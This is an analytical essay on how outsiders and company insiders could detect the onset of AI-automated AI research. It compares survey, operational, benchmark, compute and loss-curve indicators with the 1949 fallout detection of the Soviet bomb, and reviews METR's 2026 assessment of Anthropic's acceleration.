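The fall in compute needed for a given score is the indicator closest to the audit in the worked example, but it can have causes other than better research. Some new methods save more compute the larger the training run. Researchers who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design found a 6.3-fold saving at one scale and a 26-fold saving at 30 times that scale. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have become much better at research. To rule this out, an auditor would have to compare old and new methods at the same scale.

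Surveys are cheap, and they can give a little advance warning if they include a question about how much staff expect progress to speed up over the next six months. But staff may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop reporting the time saved on a task once they no longer consider it part of their job, so the measured benefit could shrink as automation advances. Researchers may also play down the AI's part in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, to protect their reputations.

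Operational records are harder to exaggerate. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens and show whether they are moving from writing code to directing and checking AI. The paper calls such a shift strong evidence of automation, although a change in company priorities could also produce one, and the software would miss thinking done away from the screen. Counts of defects and subversion attempts have a different problem. A company that searches less will find fewer, so its record would look better than a more careful rival's.

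Organisational figures seem the most reliable because accountants already collect many of them, but each can be misleading. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, a compute share of 80 percent. If chip prices rise by half, the share rises to 86 percent without any automation. Headcount may even grow right up to full automation, because AI makes people more valuable as long as a few tasks still need them. Permission lists should change early, since a company has to let AI start large training runs before that can become routine. But a list can require human approval that is only a formality in practice.

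The most promising figure in this group is the amount of compute a company uses to run AI for its own research, relative to the amount it uses to serve customers. Growth in the business alone would raise both amounts, so a rise in the ratio points more specifically to automation. But a fall in customer demand would also raise the ratio, and a more efficient model could lower it while doing more of the research. Companies also regard the figure as highly sensitive, and outsiders can estimate total compute spending but not the detailed split between research and customers.

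The paper recommends reading the metrics together so that one can make up for another's weakness. This helps to the extent that their errors are independent, but the table shows that the company is often the only source. The paper acknowledges that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggests that outside organisations collect or check some of the data. It also points out that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely moving the metrics.

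### The Soviet bomb and the filter paper

In 1949, the United States had both a forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb and a system for detecting it. The forecast was badly wrong. A July 1948 CIA memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up traces of the explosion on 3 September, during a routine flight from Japan to Alaska (Burr 2009, citing declassified documents).

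The plane carried filter paper to catch radioactive dust. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's internal journal in 1966, report that the first filter gave 85 counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50. Until 1 August the threshold had been 100. The first filter would not have reached that, but a second from the same flight, at 153, would have.

The alarm was poor evidence by itself, because the system's previous 111 alarms had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. The staff also had a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing that gave 1953 as the most likely year, and they doubted the dust could have come from a bomb.

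To settle the matter, they measured how fast the radioactivity was fading and sent more planes, which brought back over 500 radioactive samples by 16 September. Chemists identified the elements that form when atoms split. These decay at different known rates, so the ratios between them showed when the splitting had happened, and that time matched the path of the air mass back to Asia. A panel of senior scientists reviewed the alternative explanations and found them technically unlikely. Later, the mixture of plutonium isotopes in Alaskan rainwater pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. An essay in Cabinet (2009) contrasts this laborious inference with popular accounts in which detection was like seeing the light blink on an answering machine.

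The chemical results could outweigh the mistaken forecast because little else produces that mixture of elements. Suppose a staff member had put the chance of a Soviet test that summer at only 1 in 100, and the chemical results were 1,000 times as likely with a test as without one. Those results would have raised the estimate to 91 percent.

It mattered a lot that the planes were already flying. In 1947 the Air Force was given the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests. According to Physics Today (1996), a military research board approved routine flights in October 1948, when official forecasts still put a Soviet bomb years away. The Air Force had also practised on American explosions in the Pacific that spring, so it knew what fallout looked like on a filter. The programme still nearly lost its funding. While the samples were coming in, the same board ordered an end to further spending on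 it, and the board's chairman had to reverse the order.

Fallout is a lagging indicator, however. It proved that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but only after the bomb had been tested. There had been earlier signs. CIA agents had obtained details of the production in eastern Germany of purified calcium, which the Soviet project needed to make uranium metal, but Burr found that the CIA's estimators did not take them into account. The estimators were also slow to use the fallout evidence. The CIA's director reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" to Truman on 9 September, according to Foreign Policy, but on 20 September his analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

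### Whether automated research has any fallout

No known indicator of automated AI research has all the advantages that fallout had as an indicator of Soviet nuclear tests. Fallout drifted out of the Soviet Union without the government being able to stop it, had almost no other cause, and had been measured in advance. AI companies, by contrast, decide when to release their research results. A data centre's electricity demand is visible from outside, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether the chips are doing research or answering customers. No one has deliberately started automated AI research on a small scale to learn what its onset looks like, and a gradual onset would have no single moment to detect.

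A model built without human help would be a distinctive enough sign, but it would come late, and outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. An unplanned outage of AI tools might be more revealing. If a laboratory's research almost stopped during one, that would be good evidence that the research depended on AI, but not that it was accelerating, because work can depend on a tool without speeding up, as office work depends on electricity.

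The closest equivalent to the chemistry is probably a repeated controlled trial. A company would give matched teams the same chips and the same research problem, let only some of them use AI, and repeat the trial with each new model. If each model sped up research by more than the last, extra chips or staff could not explain the trend, because the trial would hold both constant. But the teams might have become better at using the tools, or the problems might have happened to suit the newer model. The likelihood ratio might be 6 or 10, but 1,000 seems implausible. The trial would also take several development cycles and use some of the time of the company's best researchers.

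The Air Force combined a sensitive alarm with a slower and much more specific test. It could tolerate 111 false alarms because it could find an innocent cause for each. Something similar could work for AI. The alarm would be a jump in the compute that a company uses for its own research agents, and the test would be an audit. But the Air Force collected its samples over the open Pacific, whereas an auditor would need the company's consent or a legal right to enter.

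## What can be seen from outside the companies

People outside AI companies can test released models, estimate how many chips the companies run, photograph their data centres and read what they publish. From this they can learn a good deal about how fast AI is improving but much less about why, because a sharp improvement could come from AI doing the research or from companies spending more on chips, data and staff.

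### One score from many tests

The best-known public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed the acceleration of 2024. It folds more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results:

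expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The factor a describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare two models that have none in common. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

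According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June 2026, so on that trend the record would have reached about 168 in early November. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Some of that lead may be noise, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166.

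The rest of the lead has several possible causes. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. Each company therefore sped up once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it may have caused Anthropic's too, and neither would need AI-driven research to explain it.

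Model size is another possible explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the scores from Anthropic's own version of the index and found that they fitted a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A company can produce such a jump by buying more chips. The steeper slope is harder to explain that way, although it is based on only a few models.

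The speed-up may also be narrower than a single score suggests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several separate measures and did not find one in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress may have sped up mainly in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes as the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent. METR times people on a set of tasks to rate each task's difficulty. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do so.

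Time horizons took a little over six months to double from 2019 through 2025, and more recently about four months. Even specialists have underestimated the pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes forecasting in January that the longest measured horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

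The 95 percent range around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its ends are more than three and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. The range was wide because the model was close to the test's ceiling.

A test measures progress less precisely once models can solve most of its tasks. Suppose a test has 50 tasks that each take people eight hours, and a model with a horizon of h hours solves a share h/(h + 8) of them. Doubling the horizon from 4 to 8 hours raises the number of solved tasks from about 17 to 25, but doubling it from 64 to 128 hours raises the number only from about 44 to 47. Luck on three tasks could produce or hide the second increase. If research sped up while models were near the maximum score, a chart of their horizons might show wider error bars and no clear bend.

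Longer tasks would let tests measure more capable AI systems, but they are expensive to make. An expert has to spend a month on a month-long task to establish its difficulty, so test-makers often guess the time instead. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes an expanded set of tasks that was already nearly saturated.

METR tried again in the autumn, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on work that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered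 none of them useful.

That weakness matters for spotting an onset, because judgement is the part of research that people have kept longest. AI could have a long horizon on checkable tasks while people still direct the research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from public benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The projected lengths are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, but the gap is too large to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of research project that AI can handle.

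METR also measured AI's contribution more directly, in a randomized trial where software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. AI models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, and a follow-up suggested that later models sped them up. But by then some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a good measure. METR now considers the method unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The trial failed partly because developers found AI too useful to give up, which is a sign of dependence but is hard to quantify.

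### Chips, power and buildings

Large data centres are hard to hide. Their chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count these cooling units in satellite photographs, compare the count with building permits, and estimate how much power the site can use. They then divide that power by what each chip needs to get a rough number of chips.

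Sales figures provide a second estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. It also estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

These figures help test the main rival explanation for faster AI progress, which is greater spending on chips. If AI progress doubled while compute kept growing at its old rate, that explanation would be weaker. But an outsider would also need to know what the chips were doing. A site with one gigawatt of power could run 500,000 chips if each needed two kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could complete 10^26 operations, a very large training run by the standards of recent law, in a little over two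 days. Overhead images would not show what the chips did for the rest of the year.

In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautioned that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

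Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in an article that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in ability than larger training runs have. A company might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it.

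The overestimates of training compute make the onset of automated AI research harder to notice. Epoch AI combines its index with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from bigger runs and how much from better software. If analysts believe that a model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26, they will count a fivefold increase in compute that never happened and underestimate the software gain by the same factor. Automated research would improve models largely through software, so this mistake would make its onset look smaller.

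Lawmakers have also relied on training compute. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use 10^26 operations as a threshold for safety duties, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10^25. A regulator who waited for a training run to exceed 10^26 operations could miss an important model.

### What a loss curve measures

The closest outsiders have come to seeing inside the research is a pair of charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published within two weeks of each other. Both show pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

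loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next)

A probability of 37 percent gives a loss of 0.99, and 47 percent gives 0.76. OpenAI uses the term log-perplexity for the same quantity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes loss as a common yardstick for safety rules and accepts that publishing it helps competitors. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761.

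Most of that fall in loss was recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for this speedup is 4 to 10 times, and that the capability index did not accelerate nearly as much.

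The onset of automated AI research might produce a sevenfold bend, but OpenAI's history offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the company was catching up after an unusually flat period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare compute.

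Anthropic's curve gives this some support. By the dates on its chart, loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. The later rate is a little over twice the earlier one, compared with seven times for OpenAI. A common cause such as better AI tools could have affected the two companies differently, but a backlog specific to OpenAI is a simpler explanation for the difference.

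Measurement problems could also distort the curve. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons. Better data could also explain a falling loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A company can hire experts to write better data or pay to have existing data filtered, so the loss can fall without anyone, human or AI, discovering a better method.

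### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. The figures 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article show how much can happen in that stage. The last column gives Anthropic's internal version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
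| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared between models from the same company. The three Sonnet models predict text equally well, but the third scores more than ten points higher than the first because of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse.

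An observer with only the loss curve would have missed the rise of reasoning models. If the breakthroughs came in reinforcement learning, the curve could stay flat through the onset of automated AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Companies could also make their loss look worse without harming their products or customers noticing, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining.

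### Models that outsiders cannot test

The most revealing points on both charts are for models that nobody outside the companies could use. Anthropic's chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026. The August model already had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released by early December. The September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's index, above Fable 5.2's 179.4. The November model scored 186.3, with a loss of 0.225, and Kaplan confirmed it was the strongest model in use at the company.

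On this index, the November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, compared with 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Outsiders can't determine the lead from Epoch AI's public index, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks. The online reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on one and about 162.5 on the other.

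OpenAI also had an unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders who tested every product on sale in November would have missed each company's best model. They learned of the gap between released and unreleased models only because Pachocki and Kaplan published it, and they learned of Anthropic's August model about four months late.

A company can also reveal a hidden model by publishing the model's work. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or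 made progress on roughly one in eleven.

The manuscripts were strong evidence of hidden ability, because no public model had produced anything comparable and mathematicians could check the results. In November, the Xena Project found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can verify. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki linked OpenAI's first groundbreaking mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That matches the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, which customers could not use until about six weeks after the manuscripts appeared. gw guesses that the mathematics came from Astra or from a model with the same pretraining.

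The manuscripts set a minimum for what the model could do by early October. They do not show when it first became able to do this, how much compute OpenAI used on each problem, or whether the model had improved OpenAI's own research. AI can also practise mathematics against a checker, so success there is weak evidence that it can choose which experiment to run. And a company has good reason to publish a theorem but not a cheaper way to train models, so it would probably keep secret the output that would best reveal the onset of automated AI research.

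Public contests avoid some of this selection. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on the same eight chips. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* sorted the improvements into those made by people and those made by AI agents. Because the hardware is fixed, faster times can't come from using more chips, and anyone can inspect the winning code. But entrants can still spend more on searching for ideas, tricks that speed up a tiny model may not help a large one, and companies may never use their best internal models to compete.

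### Release dates, papers and vacancies

Frequent releases, which journalists and investors often treat as a sign of acceleration, can be misleading. In Epoch AI's data, a new model took the top score about every 66 days between September 2024 and August 2025, and about every 44 days between August 2025 and June 2026. But the average gain shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8, so the overall pace stayed at about 15 points a year.

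A long gap between releases is no easier to interpret. It could mean that a company is keeping its best model for its own research, that a training run has failed, or that safety work has caused a delay. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Without the announcement, an outsider might have concluded that the company was keeping a new model for its own research.

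Changes in what companies publish are weak evidence of automated research. A company that stops publishing its methods may have found something valuable, but companies have long kept training compute secret for ordinary competitive reasons. Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. A company could stop hiring engineers because of automation or because its share price fell, and a company whose AI makes each researcher more productive might want more researchers.

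### Which signals separate AI from spending

| Signal | Can it separate AI's contribution from spending? | What it requires from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | No | A released model |
| METR's task lengths | No | A released or lent model |
| METR's developer trial | Yes, if developers will work without AI | A released model |
| Chips and data centres | No, but they measure the spending | Nothing |
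| Loss curves | Only alongside figures on compute, data and staff | A decision to publish |
| Work by unreleased models | No | A decision to publish |
| The NanoGPT speedrun | Partly | Released models, for the AI entries |
| Releases, papers and vacancies | No | An announcement |

Only two of the eight measures give much evidence of why progress has sped up. The developer trial has largely broken down, and it measured how much AI helps ordinary programmers, not researchers at the frontier. The speedrun continues but covers a tiny part of AI research. The others can show that progress is faster than before, and several did in November 2026, but their results would have been much the same if companies had simply bought more chips or caught up on neglected work.

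Combining signals would help most where one supplies information that another lacks. If a company published its loss curve and the compute behind each point, outsiders could check whether the improvement was larger than the added compute would explain. Anthropic has come closest to this, but for most of its models it gives only an upper limit on compute, "below 10^26". Even with exact figures, outsiders could not tell whether the improvement came from automated research, human ideas or better data.

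Outsiders depend on the companies' goodwill most for the evidence that arrives earliest. They can study satellite photographs and chip sales without any cooperation, and they need very little to test released models, because companies have to sell their products to earn money. But the signals that revealed abilities before release, the loss curves and the mathematics manuscripts, are available only because a company chose to publish them.

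That goodwill has limits. Anthropic gave METR unusual access in October and then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other leading developers to publish loss figures as well. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped updating its curve, an outsider could not tell whether the reason was a breakthrough, a failed training run or a change of policy.

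## What can be seen inside the companies, and who sees it first

People inside an AI company see its loss curves before deciding whether to publish them, and they also see a good deal that the company will never publish. News of the onset of automated AI research would therefore spread outwards from the company's staff, and most groups would learn of it later and in less detail than the group before them.

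### The order in which people would learn

Researchers and engineers would probably notice first, because they use new models before anyone else. In March 2026, Anthropic's research teams were already using Mythos Preview, which the company had not yet released. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months, a change in the work that the employee could notice without an index.

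But each of them sees only a small part of the company. An engineer who filters training data may never learn how much the filtering improved the next model. A company that fears leaks can also limit staff to one part of a project, so very few people know how the parts fit together. Employees' experience also varies from day to day. Another Anthropic employee described good days, when everything seemed automated and nothing they did mattered, and bad days, when everything broke and they realised they had lost track of their own work.

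Senior managers can see figures for the whole company, such as unreleased models' test scores, the division of compute and the amount of code AI writes. They can compare a new model with its predecessors months before customers get it. They can't see what their rivals are doing, and they can only estimate how fast their own company would have moved without AI.

Outside evaluators invited by a company are the next to see inside it. They can check the staff's impressions against the records and question the people who produced both. But the company decides when they visit, which records they can see and what they can publish.

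Government institutes usually receive a model to test, sometimes before its release. Testing can show them what the model can do, but not how much of the company's research it is doing. Investors get the disclosures a company must make when it sells shares, which describe risks in general terms. Most of the public gets a journalist's summary of one of these accounts.

The order in which people learn about faster progress can vary, and the date findings are published matters more to people outside the company than the date they are made. METR's staff began work inside Anthropic in August 2026 but published their findings in November, after the company's securities filing had warned investors about faster progress.

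### What Anthropic has published about its own research

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave these outsiders the most detailed figures yet on how much a company's staff relied on AI. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures, and that they appeared days after Anthropic began the process of going public.

Besides counting code, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams in March about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and people are known to misjudge such gains.

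Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the tools were very unlikely to be worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. An employee can honestly report four times the output even if the tools were worth less than that, because some of the extra output may be less valuable than what they would have produced first.

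Anthropic gives an example of such work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This was a large gain measured by the human time it replaced, but the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of its most urgent work, because no manager had been willing to assign an engineer to those errors for that long.

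The count of code raises the same difficulty. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code per engineer implies for research. In every model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. A simple version of such a model is:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here, s is the weight of coding in research. If s is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. The calculation assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

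Others thought the effect was much smaller. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times and in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on compute for experiments, larger training runs and data. Informed people thus disagreed about how much the same company's tools had changed research.

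Anthropic also measured how often Claude clearly completed a task without the user having to correct it, as judged by another copy of Claude. On the most open-ended coding tasks, this success rate reached 76 percent in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Changes in which tasks staff gave Claude could also affect the rate. Anthropic also used Claude as the judge when it compared its models' choices of the next research step with its researchers' choices.

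The best demonstration of AI doing research came from a study of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The score ran from zero, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules beforehand, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

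Anthropic reported in September that AI had led an estimated 26 percent of its research in August. The company's own models produced the ratings behind that figure. If a newer model rates AI's contribution higher than its predecessor did, the share could rise without any change in the work. Having outsiders rate a small sample of tasks every month would help rule this out.

Even if the ratings are right, the figure leaves out most of the help that AI gives. An engineer who works twice as fast with Claude but still directs every step adds nothing to the share of work that Claude leads. That share could therefore stay near zero while research sped up, then rise steeply when people moved from directing the work to supervising it.

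Anthropic published two other measurements with it, one of how well people oversee AI agents and one of how the company divides its compute. It also announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with about as much access as its internal risk teams. This would make the next figures easier to trust.

### Forty-five times the code

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's filing to go public. Claude was responsible for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

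The comparable figure for the second quarter was eight. If the two figures measure the same thing, each engineer's output of code grew more than fivefold in one quarter. They may not, since the earlier figure described code merged by the typical engineer and the later one code contributed per engineer, which a few very heavy users could raise. In the simple model above, a 45-fold increase would make research output about 3.6 times as large, but only if the forty-fifth line is as useful as the first. That seems doubtful when a line takes almost no effort to write.

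*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the filing also gave investors a more direct warning: Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Under the company's safety policy, capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Investors could learn from this warning that managers thought the threshold was close, which the code figures next to it would not have been enough to establish.

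OpenAI's statements about its own automation are harder to turn into a measurement. Its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is about the future, and an employee's description of largely automated training for experimental models is an anecdote. The loss figures Pachocki published measure finished models, not who did the research behind them. Kaplan, writing as a competitor, called the figures a valuable contribution because laboratories rarely share such data.

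### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether invited outsiders could detect an onset. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

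Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders had received before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, and the company's own analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR could also see when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

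METR worked from records and conversations. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was giving METR employee-level access to models, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models for this assessment. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Evaluators in this position can catch a bad argument more easily than a bad measurement, because the company has done most of the measuring.

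METR's main judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment agreed, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to those since, and found the later one 1.9 times as steep. The 95 percent range was 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't include uncertainty about METR's choice of method. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

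The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The most recent scores were the hardest to interpret because Anthropic's models were close to the maximum on many of the tests.

Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The internal models mattered more for judging whether the pace of progress had changed for good. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the internal models make that reading untenable. If he is right, people with access to those models could tell a lasting change of pace from a single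 jump before customers could.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". So the pace may have doubled well before AI could build its successor alone.

### The public report and the private one

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same month, along with the company's growing uncertainty about the risks.

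The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that it put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

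Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but a reader would act on them differently. Someone who knew only that the pace had not doubled could assume the threshold was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

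Assessments also differed on the threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the filing, Anthropic might soon meet it, but Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the company already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted text. The company and an informed reader could thus disagree about whether the threshold had been met, even though the company had written down the conditions in advance.

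An earlier review shows how much outside readers can add when they see a company's reasoning. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but not the possibility that research could speed up substantially before that point was reached.

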